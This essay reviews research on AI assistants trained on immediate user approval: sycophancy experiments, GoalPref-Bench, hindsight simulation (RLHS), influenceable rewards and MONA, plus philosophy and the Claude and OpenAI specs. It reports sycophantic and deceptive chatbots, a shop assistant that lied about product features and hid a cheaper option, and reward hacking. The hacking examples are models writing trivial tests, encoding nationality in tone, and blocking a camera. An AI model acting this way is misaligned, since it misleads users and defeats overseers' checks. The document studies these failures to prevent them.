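In the live chat, participants who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Neither a neutral style nor a label saying the response came from an AI made a significant difference. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives a possible reason. The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

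Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would therefore push it toward sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues found these effects across people with different personalities and attitudes to AI, which suggests that users who reward flattery are not rare.

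Because the researchers randomly assigned people to the two kinds of response, the difference in responses must have caused the difference in judgement. How bad the change is depends on the conflict. In the first two experiments, outsiders had already judged the person to be in the wrong. Nobody had judged the real conflicts in the third, and some of those participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also didn't ask what participants wanted from the relationship in the long run, so their reduced willingness to make peace is only indirect evidence of a conflict with their goals. All of the measurements came straight after the responses and recorded intentions, not actions.

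Other research suggests that such advice affects what people do. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. But few people adopted an AI's moral advice when Landes and colleagues paired it with poor justifications. Flattering advice may be harder to resist than poorly argued advice, since it usually recommends what the person already wanted to do.

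The fraction experiments by Liu, Christian and colleagues give more direct evidence of harm in study help, but they measured the effects of using an assistant, not of training one on approval.

No experiment described here tests every step from approval to harm with real people. Cheng and colleagues show that people approve of responses that distort their judgement. Williams and colleagues show that training on approval of harmful responses produces a harmful chatbot. The GPT-4o update suggests that this can happen in a product, although the ratings were only one of several changes. The missing experiment would train two chatbots that differ only in whether their training uses real users' ratings, give them to different groups for some months, and compare each group's progress on goals its members wrote down at the start.

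### A benchmark that sets goals against preferences

It takes fewer resources to test whether a chatbot keeps supporting a person's goal when that person pushes for something else. Kelley and Riedl (2026) built GoalPref-Bench, a set of 250 scenarios, for this purpose in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. In each scenario, a person has a long-term goal and an immediate preference that conflicts with it. For example, someone trying to keep to a budget wants reasons to buy something now.

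One AI plays the person and another plays an adviser who knows the person's goal, their preference and the relevant facts. After the adviser's first response, the person objects for ten rounds, insisting on the preference and asking for shortcuts. After each round, a third AI judges whether the adviser is still serving the goal or has given in.

The odds of the adviser giving in rose by about 40% with each round of the conversation. Giving it a short description of the person's background and personality made no significant difference. But when the person also argued from personal experience, the odds were about 4.6 times as high as with generic objections. For example, an adviser that gave in to generic objections 10% of the time would give in to these arguments about 34% of the time.

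These results come from a single model, Qwen3 235B, which played both the person and the adviser. Kelley and Riedl tested nine models on their other data sets and found that personal information had mixed effects. On requests for personal advice, it made eight of the nine models more likely to challenge how the user had framed the problem. In debates, it generally made the models more open to the user's opinion. Knowing more about someone can therefore help a chatbot disagree with them usefully, at least when its role is to advise.

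GoalPref-Bench relies on AI at every stage, with GPT-4o writing the scenarios, Qwen acting them out and GPT-4o-mini judging the results. Kelley and Riedl cite earlier findings that AI judges agree well with people, but this judgement is difficult. A person who explains that they work nights and care for a parent may be giving the adviser a good reason to change its plan, and the judge has to decide whether the new plan still serves the goal. The adviser's instructions also listed incentives to agree, such as better reviews, so it may have given in more or less often than an ordinary chatbot would.

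The scenarios also leave out every case where the immediate preference serves the goal. An adviser that refused all such preferences would get a perfect score, yet it would be a bad tutor for a student who needs to see a solution to understand the method. A fairer test would include both kinds of case and reward the adviser for telling them apart.

### Where approval and benefit coincide

What pleases people now often serves them later too. OpenAI still describes the thumbs signal as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In the Twitter audit, people slightly preferred the engagement-based feed overall. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, students gave the question-asking assistant low ratings, which were a reasonable warning because there was no sign that it taught them more. A developer who ignored those ratings, believing that students just dislike effort,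 might have kept the assistant.

A company can serve people's stated preferences without losing users. Milli and colleagues report that experts from seven large platforms agreed that using surveys about individual posts in ranking can help platforms keep users. In an experiment they cite, moving hostile posts lower in people's Twitter feeds didn't reduce how much those people liked and shared posts.

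In each of these failures, the person couldn't see what mattered when they reacted, or had a reason not to look at it. The user with the failed booking couldn't see the error message. Participants in the live chats were talking to a chatbot that rarely mentioned the other side of their conflict. The simulated therapy patients gave their ratings long before any harm could appear. Approval is a better guide when people can see the benefit before they give a rating. If the student asks why her program crashes and the suggested fix works, her thumbs-up is good evidence that the assistant solved the problem, but much weaker evidence that she could fix the same error in the exam.

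## Training on later outcomes

A developer could ask the student again after the exam, when she knows whether she could fix the error by herself. But waiting two weeks for every rating would make training very slow, so researchers have tried simulating what happens in the meantime.

### Rating with hindsight

When someone rates advice as soon as a conversation ends, the rating depends on how they expect the advice to turn out. The chatbot has just influenced that expectation, so it can earn a better rating by making people too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose removing this incentive through *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*. It works in four steps:

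1. The chatbot advises a customer, who acts on the advice, for example by buying a television.
2. A *world model*, an AI that predicts what will happen, simulates the result.
3. A rater sees the result and decides whether this conversation or another one was more satisfactory.
4. The developers train the chatbot toward the preferred conversations, as in ordinary RLHF.

During training, the language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, the world model and the rater.

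The main test is set in a shop with three products of the same kind. The chatbot knows their features, but the customer has to ask about them. Each customer needs one particular feature. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. Suppose a customer needs an 8K television, and the shop has 8K models at $1,475 and $1,807 and a 4K model at $953. Buying these would score 1, 0.82 and −1, respectively.

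Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, in several ways. The ratings below run from −1 to 1:

| Training | Simulated customers' rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, large simulator | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, chatbot's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The first chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. It got almost perfect ratings, but no purchase can score below −1, so we can tell from its purchase scores that at least 71% of its customers must have bought something without the feature they needed.

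The researchers then tested two versions of a newer model, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people. Each person shopped once and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether their purchase had the feature and chose whether to keep it, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
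| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would see almost no difference between these chatbots.

The study took only about five minutes, though, so "later" meant a few minutes later. Nobody really bought a television, and the researchers told participants what they needed. Hindsight corrected a false belief about a product, but participants didn't face a conflict between a want and a goal. Hindsight might also help with temptation, since the student would no longer be tempted by the finished solution after her exam, but this study didn't test that.

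### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's mistakes do less harm than a rater's overly hopeful expectations, because the chatbot's words don't affect the simulated result. Training therefore doesn't reward the chatbot for sounding optimistic. Their results support this, since the smaller simulator was less accurate but worked nearly as well.

But an error that the chatbot can't influence can still favour the wrong response. In the student example with γ = 0.9, hints have a return of 10.09, and a copied solution has a return of 4.9 plus 8.1 times her chance of passing. Her real chance after copying is 10%. A simulator that put it at 50% would still rank hints first, because the ranking changes only above 64%. But if the simulator assumed that copying teaches as much as working through hints, it would put her chance at 90% and rank the solution first, and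 further training would reinforce giving her the solution.

The simulation can also omit relevant information. In one of Liang's examples, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $770 and $950. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. The chatbot wasn't penalized for hiding the cheaper one, because the purchase had adjustable racks and this kind of hindsight covers only the product the customer bought. Revealing every product's details would expose the omission, but real customers rarely learn that much about things they didn't buy.

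Hindsight can also stop too early. Liang and colleagues prove that looking N steps ahead gives the difference in value between two ways of behaving to within

γ^(N+1) × (range of rewards) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards that vary by up to 10, looking 20 steps ahead leaves an error of up to 10.9. Looking 50 steps ahead reduces the maximum error to 0.5, provided the simulator predicts all 50 steps correctly.

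### The argument for longer horizons

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader case for considering long-term effects. The paper, written mostly by researchers at Google, uses "alignment myopia" to mean training on immediate preferences without enough attention to what follows. It reviews evidence on thinking skills, relationships, emotions and people's sense of identity and agency. In each area, it finds benefits that users notice at once and possible harms that build up with repeated use. For example, it cites a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI raised productivity at first but expertise gradually eroded, which could happen even if every conversation deserved a good rating.

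This is a stronger argument for measuring long-term effects than for blaming the training method. Denton and colleagues accept that training is only one cause, and specialists might lose expertise by using any tool that does part of their work.

Recommender systems show that optimising for later outcomes can still fail users. Early systems optimised clicks, views and likes. When researchers and platforms saw that these often diverged from users' longer-term interests, they turned to "long-term value", measured mainly by whether users stayed and kept engaging. Denton and colleagues report that such measures often fail to address problems like addiction, or make them worse. Retention is measured later than clicks, but it is still a proxy for users' interests. In Kleinberg's model of the video app, it would reveal the problem only when the student suddenly stopped using the app.

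In *Position* (August 2026), Anderson, Kumar and colleagues make the more specific proposal that AI companies offer at least one optional mode trained and tested for long-term well-being. The user would choose a *concierge* that does the task, a *collaborator* that thinks it through with them, or a *coach* that challenges them. Companies could keep optimising for immediate preferences in work such as coding and summarising. If the student chose the coach, her choice would also be evidence about her goal.

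Anderson and colleagues argue that instructions and a good interface can't substitute for changing the training, because a model trained for approval would keep working against its instructions. GoalPref-Bench gives this some support, since its adviser knew the person's goal but became more likely to give in with each round of objections.

### Delay, attribution and cost

A developer who trained the assistant on exam results would get only one number per student, and would get it late. Students also learn from lectures, friends and other chatbots, so that number may depend little on the assistant.

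Randomly assigning students to two versions of the assistant would control for the outside influences, but it takes a lot of students. If one version raises the pass rate from 60% to 65%, a standard trial needs about 1,500 students per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial would give the developer a single comparison and wouldn't show which replies made the difference. Liang and colleagues, by contrast, collected 11,000 simulated preferences for each task.

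Denton and colleagues add that diary studies and surveys that follow people over time are hard to scale up, and that their findings usually arrive too late to affect how developers train a model. Anderson and colleagues describe three signals that could help, from cheapest to most expensive:

- *Features of a single reply* that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider someone else's perspective.
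- *Predictions of how a conversation will turn out*, from a model that sees only part of it. Developers could turn these into potential-based bonuses, which reward progress without changing which behaviour is best.
- *Comparisons of whole conversations by their results*, such as preferring those that led to less regret.

The signals that are easier to collect are proxies for those that are harder to collect. Unless developers check these proxies against later outcomes, a chatbot might learn to mention other perspectives as a verbal habit. Follow-up surveys also collect sensitive information, so Anderson and colleagues want them to be optional and minimal. But if the surveys are optional, the people who answer may differ from those who don't.

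### A reason to change the person

Even an accurate report of later satisfaction can be a poor training target. RLHS's mathematical model assumes that a person's preferences are fixed, so the chatbot can improve a hindsight rating only by improving the result. If preferences can change, it can also improve the rating by changing them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine that Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might do better by easing her health worries until she enjoyed fast food without guilt.

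In their model, a person's reward function depends on their *cognitive state*, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change that state. In the simplest case, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing him the theories turns him into a believer, and leaving him alone turns him back. The two versions of Bob score the system's actions differently:

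| | Leave him alone | Show him theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob before any influence | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob scores each action when it happens. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Showing him theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, because he is a believer from the second step on. Over two steps, leaving him alone earns 20 and showing him theories earns 0, so a system that maximizes the two-step total leaves him alone.

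If Bob instead scores everything at the end, the system can show him a theory, turn him into a believer, and get a score of 100 instead of 10 when he looks back. Later judgement therefore gives the system a reason to influence the judge, even if it plans only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF resembles this case, since raters judge a response after it may already have persuaded them.

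It seems natural to say that Bob's original preferences should decide. But Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch while an AI trainer considers nudging her to exercise. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100, and energised Diana scores it at 100. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, and no rule based only on these numbers can do both. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules:

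| Whose judgement counts | What the system does to Bob | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Shows him theories | Rewards changing him if the horizon is long enough |
| Bob's at the end | Shows him theories | Ignores his earlier objections |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone | Would keep him a believer if he started as one |
| Bob's, as he would have developed without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping him develop any better |
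| Bob's at each moment, but the system may not alter his development | Leaves him alone | May rule out almost everything useful |
| Bob's now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Misses later harm |
| One version of Bob that the designer selects | Depends on the version | Somebody has to select it |
| Every version's, and none may do worse than with no system | Leaves him alone | May permit only inaction |

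Relying on the preferences someone starts with can also push them into a life they dislike. For example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would be unhappy as one. A system that follows his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one. A system that looks only one step ahead can favor clickbait, which raises engagement now but erodes users' trust later. A longer horizon takes that loss of trust into account, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

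These examples are tiny and use numbers that Carroll and colleagues invented, so they prove that each rule can fail but don't show how often it would. Forbidding all influence isn't practical either. A good tutor may lead a student to enjoy solving problems, which changes what satisfies her. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) also brings together research suggesting that people form preferences partly by acting and by answering questions. For example, people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. It is therefore hard to know how someone would have developed without an AI system, and a follow-up survey might itself change the preferences it measures.

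### Looking ahead without optimising ahead

A "longer horizon" can mean two things. RLHS lengthens the horizon for *judging*, which is how far ahead consequences count when someone scores an action. Raising γ lengthens the horizon for *optimising*, which is how many of its own future scores a system takes into account when it acts. In Bob's case, raising γ gives the system a reason to accept −100 now in exchange for better scores from the person Bob becomes.

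Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine a long horizon for judging with a short one for optimising. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the system maximises

immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much a step will help later on. Scores for later steps don't count, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0. A teacher could approve of giving a student hints tonight because they should help her in the exam. The assistant would learn to give hints, but it would have no incentive tonight to make her easier to please next week.

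The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, with the same rewards for both:

- *Programming:* Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, wrote tests for a task and then code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests. Its code scored well on those tests and badly on separate, better ones. With MONA, the measured score was lower but the code was better.
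- *Loans:* The model summarised an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone. For example, it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it did about as well as possible without using nationality.
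- *Boxes:* In a small grid world, an agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the task when it sees this happen. An agent with a long optimising horizon blocked the camera with one box and collected the reward for both. The MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped.

MONA's drawback is that a system won't learn a good strategy if the overseer can't see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably never have found it. The researchers wrote in 2025 that current systems probably didn't need MONA, and that they were preparing for much more capable ones. The trade-off can be gradual. In the box experiment, poor approval made a fully short-sighted agent less reliable, but a somewhat longer horizon restored good performance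 without leading the agent to block the camera.

The evidence is narrow because the researchers designed each setting to contain a multi-step exploit, and the two language-model tasks had only two steps. MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that need only one step, including flattery. If Bob gives the approval himself after seeing a theory, a model trained with MONA will still show him that theory.

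Farquhar and colleagues disagree with Liang and colleagues about whether approval should depend on results. In a further loan experiment, they let a frozen copy of the model make the decision and based approval on how good that decision was. The system went back to hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries. They therefore want approval to depend on whether a step looks sensible to the overseer, and expect this to be safer than hindsight for very capable systems. Liang's results show that a chatbot can make a bad choice look sensible, which is the weakness of foresight. Hindsight seems a better fit when outcomes are easy to check and hard to manipulate, as in a supervised exam, but foresight seems safer when the system could tamper with the measurement or the person making it.

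### Keeping options open

Both approaches need someone to judge what is good for the person. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by having an assistant increase a person's *empowerment*, which is how much the person's own actions determine what happens later. If someone can reliably bring about any one of n outcomes, their empowerment is log₂ n bits. Suppose the student could complete any of eight follow-up projects after learning to program, but only two after copying her way through the course. Her empowerment would be 3 bits in the first case and 1 bit in the second. The assistant would choose hints without knowing which project she wanted, and it would gain nothing by making her easier to satisfy.

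Myers and colleagues tested the idea in simulations, including the cooking game Overcooked. These tests provide little evidence about goals that last for months. The measure also depends on the time horizon. If the horizon is only tonight, the finished solution may give the student more options, because it frees her evening. The measure also counts outcomes regardless of whether they matter to her, so seven projects she would never start can outweigh the one she cares about.

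Commitment is the hardest case because pursuing a goal often means giving up alternatives. The student who asked her teachers not to offer "the option to be lazy" wanted fewer options, but an assistant that maximised her options for the evening would have kept the button.

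## Who decides which goal counts

The main objection to serving goals over wants is that it gives AI companies an excuse for *paternalism*, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good without their consent. A company could dismiss any request it disliked as a momentary want and describe whatever it preferred as the user's real goal. The student who asked her teachers not to offer "the option to be lazy" was limiting her own later choices. But if she had never asked, and an assistant withheld the solution because it inferred that she wanted to learn, the assistant would be choosing for her.

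How serious this is depends on what the system controls. If an assistant declines to write a program, the student can get one from another chatbot. It would be worse if the assistant gave her a deliberately vague answer and presented it as its best, because she wouldn't know there was anything to object to. It would be even worse if an AI system managed her savings and refused to release them.

### Adding up satisfied wants

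In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit makes a well-known argument for giving goals priority. He asks readers to imagine that someone gives them an addictive drug. They will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire isn't unpleasant in itself, but it becomes very painful if they don't satisfy it within an hour. The injection brings no pleasure or pain. They will have enough of the drug for life, so they can always satisfy the desire at once.

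If a life goes better the more desires it satisfies, with stronger desires counting for more, then the drug greatly improves a person's life. Over 50 years, it adds about 18,000 extremely strong desires and satisfies every one. Yet Parfit expects that most people would turn it down. Counting the share of satisfied desires instead doesn't solve the problem, because the drug can raise that too. Someone who satisfies six of ten desires a day (60%) would satisfy seven of eleven (64%) with the drug.

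Parfit's solution is to distinguish local desires from global ones, which are about a whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. The desire for this morning's injection is local, while the desire not to live as an addict is global. Parfit finds the theory more plausible when only global desires count. Momentary wants are mostly local, and a long-term goal is usually global because the person judges a stretch of their life by it.

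An AI product can resemble the drug if it creates wants and then satisfies them. Suppose the student relies on her assistant so much that she can no longer start an exercise without it. She will make more requests than before, and the assistant will satisfy them all, so a company that measures success by the number of satisfied requests would count this as a success.

Parfit's readers reject the drug by consulting their own global desires. His argument is therefore a reason to ask people what they want for their lives, and it doesn't support letting a company decide this for them. It also helps only where people have such desires, and many have no single goal by which they rank everything else.

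### What wants have in their favour

Some pleasures are worthwhile even if they serve no further goal, and watching another episode at midnight can be one of them. An assistant that asked how each joke, song or dessert served the user's long-term plans would be tiresome. It would also misunderstand those plans, since most people's idea of a good life includes plenty of evenings spent on enjoyment alone.

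Goals can also be bad guides. The student may have inherited hers from her parents, or kept it long after the job she wanted disappeared. Sometimes the goal itself harms the person. Someone with an eating disorder may organise every day around losing weight but still want to eat at lunchtime, and an assistant that always favoured goals over momentary wants would help her starve.

Repeated wants can also show that a goal needs changing. If the student avoids programming every evening but happily spends hours designing the look of her app, her momentary wants may be evidence of which career would suit her. A system that treated every evening she avoided programming as a lapse would help her ignore that evidence.

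### Well-being as success in one's goals

Some philosophers hold that success in one's goals is part of what makes a life go well. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argues that people's well-being depends largely on how well they do in goals that they willingly hold and that are worth pursuing. For Raz, a successful gambler who does nothing else has a less successful life than a farmer who looks after his livestock. Simon Keller disagrees that the goals must be worth pursuing. In *Welfare and the Achievement of Goals* (2004), he argues that achieving any goal makes a person better off in one respect, even if the goal is irrational or self-destructive. Other losses can still outweigh that benefit.

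This disagreement affects who decides which goal counts. An assistant that aimed at well-being would have to judge whether the student's goal was worth pursuing on Raz's view, but on Keller's it would only need to find out whether the goal was hers. It would still have to weigh the harm a self-destructive goal might do.

Keller also distinguishes achieving a goal from having a desire come true, because achievement requires effort. If the student's goal is to solve the exercise herself, an assistant that hands her the solution prevents her from achieving it. If her goal is to launch an app for her running club, the assistant could write much of the code and the launch would still be her achievement, just as a building can be an architect's achievement even if she laid none of the bricks. So the amount of help that serves a person depends on which parts of the work their goal requires them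 to do themselves.

These accounts work best when goals stay fixed. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew asks how people should choose when the choice will change what they value. He proposes that they treat their past, present and future selves somewhat like a group and take a weighted average of what those selves value.

Suppose the student finds programming dull, but would come to love it if she kept practising. The scores are invented:

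| | Her score now | Her later self's score | Average, later self weighted 20% | Average, later self weighted 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep practising | 4 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Copy and move on | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Practising wins if her later self gets more than 40% of the weight. Pettigrew leaves people much freedom in choosing the weights, which seems reasonable when someone is choosing for herself. When an assistant chooses for her, whoever sets the weight decides how much her present dislike of programming matters. The assistant may also be able to influence which later self she becomes.

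*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* raises a more basic objection, that this kind of averaging ignores the practical unity that makes someone one person. The student usually makes a plan and expects to carry it out, rather than thinking of herself as negotiating with a stranger who will sit her exam.

### Six targets for alignment

The philosopher Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, discussed the same six targets that Korinek and Balwit later listed, and found a problem with each. Applied to the student, they give different answers:

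| Target | What the assistant gives her | Gabriel's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The solution, exactly as she asked | A literal reading can defeat the purpose, as when King Midas turned everything he touched to gold |
| Expressed intentions | A solution that does what she meant | People can intend things that are misinformed or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | The solution, since she usually takes it | People choose things that harm them |
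| Informed preferences | Hints, if she would choose them knowing their effect on the exam | A fully informed person can still have a harmful goal |
| Interests | Whatever leaves her better off, probably hints | Something can be in a person's interest without being right |
| Values | Whatever the chosen moral principles require | People reasonably disagree about the principles |

Moving from wants to goals takes the assistant roughly from the third row to the fourth. Gabriel points out that this means correcting people's observed choices by some standard of good reasoning. That standard is one of the normative assumptions that observation can't supply. A system could avoid that problem by using interests instead. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about the basic parts of well-being, such as health, education and social relationships, than about which aims are rational. But he also lists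 autonomy among those parts, so an assistant that protected the student's education by overriding her decisions would damage one of her interests to serve another.

Gabriel also warns that preferences adapt to circumstances. He quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people with few opportunities and little hope may become reconciled to having less. Goals can adapt in the same way. If teachers have always told the student that she is bad at technical subjects, "I just want to pass" may be a goal she settled for. An assistant that accepted it without question would respect her stated goal but also help keep her expectations low.

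Gabriel favours the last target, because moral principles can combine a person's own direction with fixed limits. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, leaves people free to do as they like unless they harm others. Gabriel thinks the main task is to find a fair way to select principles when people disagree. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects that it is far from clear how to put such abstract principles into practice. The student's case supports this objection, because an assistant that agreed to follow moral principles would still have to decide which to apply. Mill's principle would let her have the solution, since copying a practice exercise mainly hurts her. A principle of fairness to her classmates might forbid it if the exercise counts toward a grade.

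### What a good assistant would do

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors propose the narrower target of aligning an AI system with the norms suited to its role. They argue that everyone affected should negotiate those norms. For a general-purpose chatbot, the standard is what a good assistant would do. A good assistant admits that it may not know what someone wants. It recognises that some choices are hard and informs the person without trying to optimise their life. It understands that a person's values can take priority over their immediate requests, and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also considers other people, so it might refuse to help with a plan that would hurt someone.

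They argue that developers already do something like this without saying so. When raters compare two responses for RLHF, they usually judge which is more helpful or truthful. Their answers show how well each response meets a standard for assistants, but reveal little about what the raters want for their own lives.

The proposal suits the student in one respect, because an AI's role can settle whether it should teach her or do the work for her when her request doesn't. An AI tutor asked for a finished exercise should usually teach, while a coding tool for programmers should usually write the code. She could choose the kind of help she gets by opening one or the other, without explaining her long-term plans.

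It helps least with a general-purpose assistant, which students use as a tutor and programmers use as a tool. Two of the norms for a good assistant also conflict in her case, because her values may take priority over her request, but the assistant shouldn't try to run her life. The paper leaves the full list of norms for society to decide. That is modest and probably right, but companies will write the norms until society does.

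The paper also suggests that a single reward can work in narrow settings where people are willing to trade their values off against each other, such as maths homework. That seems right when a student only has to balance correctness against brevity, but wrong when the homework is also her preparation for an exam. A developer therefore can't tell from the task alone whether the setting is narrow enough.

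### Thick models of value

Another proposal is to give AI systems a better description of values. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a list of preferences records what people choose but not why. Someone who puts their career before their relationships looks the same in the data whether they are ambitious or under pressure from their family. Written principles can be too vague. In the paper's example, a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. A system told only to "be helpful" could decide to give her the answers, refuse so that she learns, or explain the concepts, because the instruction doesn't specify how helpfulness relates to learning or honesty.

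One proposal is to use *thick models of value*, which set rules for what can count as a value without saying which values people should have, much as a grammar restricts how people form sentences but not what they say. One rule is that a value must be part of living well and not just a means to something else, so "acquiring wealth" wouldn't qualify. Another is that a new value counts as an improvement only if it corrects an error or omission in the old one, or explains when each of two conflicting values should take priority. This could help a system distinguish a student who has reconsidered her career from one whom an app has worn down.

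The most developed example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method by Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Some people who first wanted the chatbot to quote the Bible decided, on reflection, that they cared about whether the girl could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether someone who moves from one value to another becomes wiser, and the researchers combine these judgements into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

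That result is encouraging for such a divisive subject, but it shows that people accept the procedure, not that a chatbot trained on the graph would serve them better. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

The rules for what counts as a value can also be paternalistic. One student in the Python course only wanted to pass and get a degree. A degree is usually a means to a job, so a system that counted only non-instrumental values would leave out the one thing he said he wanted. Edelman and colleagues could reply that an assistant can serve his near-term goals while protecting his deeper values. But someone still has to judge which of his aims are deeper, and a means can turn into an end, as it did for the rats in Parkinson's experiment.

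Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, also wants AI developers to pay more attention to context, but she doubts that values are suitable targets for optimisation, however precisely developers define them. She compares such optimisation to eighteenth-century German forestry, in which foresters replaced mixed woodland with evenly spaced timber trees. Yields rose at first, but clearing the undergrowth had removed much of what kept the soil healthy, and generations later the forests began to die.

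She also asks who has the authority to interpret other people's behaviour. In the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's account of Balinese cockfights, men stake much of a year's income at even odds on a visibly weaker bird. Geertz found that the bets were about loyalty and standing in the community, though an outsider might see an urge that conflicts with the goal of having money. An assistant that talked a man out of his bet to protect his savings would serve a goal that mattered less to him than the one he was pursuing.

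### How Anthropic writes it down

AI companies can't wait for philosophers to agree, so they put their answers into documents that describe how their models should behave. In Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Askell and Carlsmith list five things that Claude should attend to when it helps someone. The examples in the middle column are theirs:

| What to attend to | Example | In the student's case |
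|---|---|---|
| Immediate desires | Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several | A working solution to tonight's exercise |
| Final goals | Someone fixing one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs | Being able to program in the exam |
| Background desiderata (unstated standards) | Claude shouldn't switch to a different programming language | Code that uses only what she has learned so far |
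| Autonomy | Claude can object to how a user wants to fix a bug, but should then do it their way | Her right to decide how she studies |
| Wellbeing | Claude might notice the stress of a user whose boss is threatening to fire them | Two weeks of late nights |

The list doesn't rank these items, so Claude has to balance them. Final goals and wellbeing are reasons to give the student hints, while immediate desires and autonomy are reasons to give her the solution. The lack of a ranking is deliberate, since Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer judgement to strict rules, partly because rules fail in situations nobody expected. A rule against giving out solutions, for example, would also stop Claude from helping a teacher prepare an answer key.

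They do give a test for one part of the problem. Claude may let people depend on it in ways they "would endorse on reflection". A person's dependence can fail this test even if they haven't said they want to learn, as long as Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence isn't in their interest.

This test defers to what the user would decide after thinking it over, which Claude can only infer. It is close to Gabriel's informed preferences and has the same weakness, since somebody has to decide what counts as enough reflection. The student might endorse copying when she thinks about it on a tired evening and regret it after the exam. Letting Claude infer what is in her interest also allows for the paternalism that critics fear.

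Askell and Carlsmith try to limit that risk. They warn Claude against assuming too much about what people "really" want, and tell it to ask when a request is truly ambiguous. They don't want it to lecture people or doubt their ability to make informed decisions. It also shouldn't quietly give someone a weaker version of what they asked for, which rules out the deliberately vague answer to the student. If Claude helps with only part of a task, it should make that clear, but it doesn't always have to explain why.

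### How OpenAI writes it down

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) ranks instructions by who gives them, with the company's own rules first, then instructions from developers who build products on its models, then those from users. Below these are guidelines that a user can override just by the way they talk. OpenAI says it puts as many of its instructions as possible at this lowest level, partly to avoid being paternalistic. One of its examples of why a model needs defaults is close to the student's case. When someone asks for code, the model has to decide whether to explain it or just deliver it.

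According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company doesn't want its models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be judging morality on a very broad scale. The models are meant to avoid sycophancy by default, and OpenAI says it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". That commitment rules out the crude pursuit of engagement but leaves open who decides which time on the site is beneficial.

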